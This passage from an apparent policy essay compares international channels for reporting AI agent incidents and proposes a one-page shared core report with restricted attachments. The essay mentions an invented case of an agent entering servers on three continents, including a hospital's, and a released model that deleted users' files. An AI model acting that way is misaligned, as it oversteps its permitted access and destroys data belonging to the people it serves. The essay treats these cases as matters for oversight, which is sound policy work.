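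All three places in the example belong to the network of AI safety institutes, Germany through the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network could help them compare what they learn about the model from the agent's behaviour. But it has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and its members have concentrated on how to test models. At their 2026 meeting in Seoul they discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. They are not known to have used the network to share a report of a real incident.

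The OECD's common reporting framework gives countries a shared way to describe incidents, but it doesn't provide a channel for sending reports. It would help a Japanese official compare a German report with an Australian one. The European Commission says in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that it tries to align with the framework wherever possible. The OECD also runs a public monitor that has listed real agent incidents, including the released model that deleted users' files. Such a catalogue can help researchers find patterns, but it would have been too slow for the hospital.

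The fourth route is between two rivals, the United States and China. On 25 September, they announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the subject super intelligence, while the Chinese government called it AI. Neither announcement defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November.

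The channel between the US and China was still unfinished in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were creating a direct line so that each could quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as proposed.

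If the agent in the invented case had also entered a Chinese server, the finished channel might have let the US government explain that this was an accident rather than an attack, which could be very valuable during a political crisis. But the US government could only do this if the developer had promptly told it about the incident.

| Route | What it could carry in the example | Has it carried a real agent incident? |
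| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 78(5) of the AI Act | The AI Office's information, to countries with a confidentiality agreement | None publicly known |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Technical lessons about the model's behaviour | None publicly known |
| OECD common reporting framework | A description that countries can compare | The OECD's monitor lists some, but as a public catalogue |
| US–China channel | A warning from one government to the other about its own models | No sign of any; still in development in mid-November |

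The fastest channel may be the older one between national cyber agencies, which already warn one another about dangerous software flaws. They could share details of the flaw in the statistics software without first agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, but they would be less useful for explaining why the agent acted as it did.

Some companies are adding their own arrangements. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October that covers incident response as well as model testing, The Straits Times reports. This could get Singapore a faster answer from Anthropic than going through EU or US authorities would, but the agreement does not cover other developers' agents.

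### Would a single shared report work?

It would be simpler if the developer could write one report and send it to every government concerned. Officials would work from the same facts and would not have to compare several versions to find a correction. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that even rivals could agree on what an AI incident is, which would help their national systems work together. The governments would also have to agree on which incidents need reporting and who receives which details. Lehane likewise favours common international standards, with each government setting its own deadline.

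*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a Future Society report by Caio Vieira Machado, George Gor and Omer Bilgin that argues for shared incident infrastructure across borders and recommends a legal right of access to incident data. Such a right would matter if the developer's report left something out, because a shared form by itself only passes on what the developer chose to write.

The risk of leaks is a serious objection to sending a report to several governments. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a company that expects leaks will put less in its reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and gives the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. It contrasts this with European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying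 details, and avoids punishing people for honest reports.

Removing names from an aviation report can hide who was involved because there are many airlines and frequent incidents, but only a few companies train frontier AI models. A report about an American developer, an unreleased prototype and three servers on three continents would identify the company to most readers in the field. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a version of this problem, in which rare combinations of categories can reveal the subject of a report. Anonymity would work better for yearly statistics than for a report that officials need within a week.

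The national security objection is harder to answer. A full report could show a foreign government what an unreleased model can do, how American companies try to contain it, and which government systems have weak spots. If the report described the flaw in the statistics software, a recipient could exploit it before the victims repaired it. The US government might refuse to let a developer send the report to China, and Australia might object if thirty governments received an account of its state agency's defences.

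These objections rule out sending everyone the same full report, but they are much weaker against a one-page core report with restricted attachments. The core would contain the dates, the countries, the type of organisation, whether the model was on sale, whether the agent still had access, and what remained unknown. Technical details of the flaw would go only to the victims, the software's maker and the cyber agencies helping them. The AI Office and other regulators with a legal claim would get the analysis of the model. If a government made the developer hold back an attachment, the developer could at least disclose in the core report that it existed.

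Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body, separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a mechanism that mixes them up may serve none of them well. The hospital needs help with its server, the AI Office needs to judge the developer, and other AI companies need to know whether their own tests have the same weakness. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI companies could share lessons through an AI version of the information-sharing centres that other high-risk industries use. It finds that they currently share such lessons inconsistently, if at all.

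Even the shared core has a drawback, because the developer would have to write it for the country that gives reporting companies the least protection. A lawyer worried about a Californian lawsuit might remove the sentence the German hospital needs most, which says that the settings file may contain passwords. The developer should therefore send each victim its own message first and send out the shared core later that day.
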